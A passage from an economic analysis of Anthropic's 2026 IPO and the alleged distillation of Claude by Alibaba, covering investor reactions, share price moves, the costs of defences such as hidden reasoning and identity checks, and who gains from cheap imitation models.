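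Rolfes was less worried. He said that if Alibaba had copied Claude, that could prove the value of the original. He compared investors to car buyers who want the newest model even though a used one is cheaper. The comparison works only while the newest AI model is clearly better than the copy, and customers with simple tasks may be happy with the cheaper copy.

Anthropic listed copying among the risks to its business in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic warned that distillation could make Claude less distinctive, let competitors launch cheaper products, and reproduce Claude's abilities without its safety controls. Companies list risks broadly in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how large a loss Anthropic expects.

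New Constructs, a financial research firm, gave the harshest verdict, citing Anthropic's losses and the many open-source models: "We don't think Anthropic has a viable business" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic’s record $81.3 billion IPO triggers public doubts over safety*, Global Times). This objection would hold even if every open-source developer had worked honestly. Cloutier and colleagues describe the same fear in milder terms, saying that if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the price, models become a commodity and the leading labs' profit margins collapse.

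Most investors were more optimistic at first. On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). In June Osmonbekov had mentioned a possible value of $1 trillion, so the accusation and the months of alleged copying that followed had not kept the price down.

The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, closed at $97.17, and had dropped to $81.91 by the close on 24 November. Copying is a poor explanation for that fall. *Anthropic首秀“高开低走”* (Lü, 2026) attributes the weak start to doubts about whether AI will ever repay the industry's borrowing and investment. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu also fell, by 11% and 7% on 20 November, though they might have risen if investors thought the followers were winning. Some analysts remained bullish throughout. *Anthropic Tumbles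 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the investment bank Canaccord set a target of $135.

### What a developer can do and who pays for it

Most ways a developer can protect its lead also drive away some customers. In the invented example, a defence that lengthens the lead from four months to five is worthwhile only if it reduces monthly earnings by less than a fifth, because five months at $400 million bring in the same $2 billion as four months at $500 million.

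The burden of hiding a model's reasoning falls mostly on customers who need to understand why an agent failed. The developer loses few of them to its main competitors because, as Javaheri and colleagues note, GPT, Claude and Gemini all return only summaries. A customer who insists on reading the full reasoning has to use an open-weight model, so this defence gives the followers a small selling point.

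Closer identity checks, like those Anthropic announced in February, burden honest customers, some of whom will go to a provider with fewer checks. Monitoring can also drive customers away, as Mowshowitz thinks Fable's data retention did.

Anthropic says it is withholding Mythos because the model is dangerous, but the decision also keeps ordinary distillers from copying it. Anthropic also gives up income from customers who would have paid for the model. How much a delay costs depends on the competition. If the only rivals are copiers, they can't start until the model goes on sale, so a delay only postpones Anthropic's income. If OpenAI is about to release a model as good, Anthropic loses sales each month it waits.

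Cutting prices makes a copy less attractive and benefits customers at once, but shareholders lose more than the size of the cut suggests. Suppose the $500 million a month in the example is earned on $1 billion in sales, after running costs. A 25% price cut that attracts no new customers would reduce those earnings by $250 million, or half. Forrester says that some organizations have already cut back on Claude because of its cost, so lower prices might win back some business. Cloutier and colleagues mention that in August providers were refilling subscribers' usage allowances early, which is a less visible form of discount.

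Finally, a developer can tolerate some copying, as Anthropic partly did when it kept Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on sale while banning the accounts it linked to Alibaba. Anthropic can afford this for now. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had $131 billion on hand, and its newly issued shares brought in another $79 billion before fees. A smaller developer with one good model and little cash could not survive the same losses, so copying may do the most harm to new companies that hope to challenge Anthropic.

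### Who gains from cheap models

If an equally good model arrives two months early and pushes prices down to running costs, customers save the $1 billion that the developer in the example loses. People who couldn't afford the original model also benefit. Society as a whole loses only if developers respond by creating fewer or weaker models. Patent law deals with the same conflict between low prices and the incentive to invent by giving inventors a temporary monopoly, but no legislature has decided how long an AI developer's lead should last.

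Researchers benefit because they can inspect and retrain a published model. Much of the research on how to protect models like Claude depends on Alibaba's models. Javaheri and colleagues used Qwen models as teachers and students in their tests of distillation defences, and so did Jiang. Smaller companies can adapt an open-weight model to their own data and run it without asking the developer's permission or worrying that it will be withdrawn, as Fable was in June.

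These benefits don't excuse fake accounts or stolen cards, and a lab could provide the same benefits with a model it had trained honestly. But they mean that Anthropic's customers and its shareholders want different things. A company with a leading model gains if governments treat cheap imitations as a danger, because restrictions on the imitators also protect its prices.

Public reports describe both commercial and security motives. Chinese state media have a strong interest in presenting Anthropic as a monopolist, but Chen and Zhang quote a Bloomberg report that describes the American labs' worries in similar terms. It says imitations could undercut them on price and draw away customers, as well as threaten national security. ChinaTechNews says that Anthropic's letter to the senators also mentioned the rise of cheaper Chinese competitors.

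The security argument can be right even if the motive for making it is commercial, and that argument has already hurt Anthropic once. Zhou notes that Anthropic's prospectus warns that export restrictions like those of June could happen again, and could last longer or cover more models. Rolfes thinks the company wants enough regulation to protect its lead over China but not enough to hamper its own business.

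Acting against fraudulent accounts and the resellers behind them would make covert copying harder and leave cheap models on the market. Banning those models would also harm American companies that use them but had nothing to do with the copying, because they would have to pay more for Claude or one of its few rivals.
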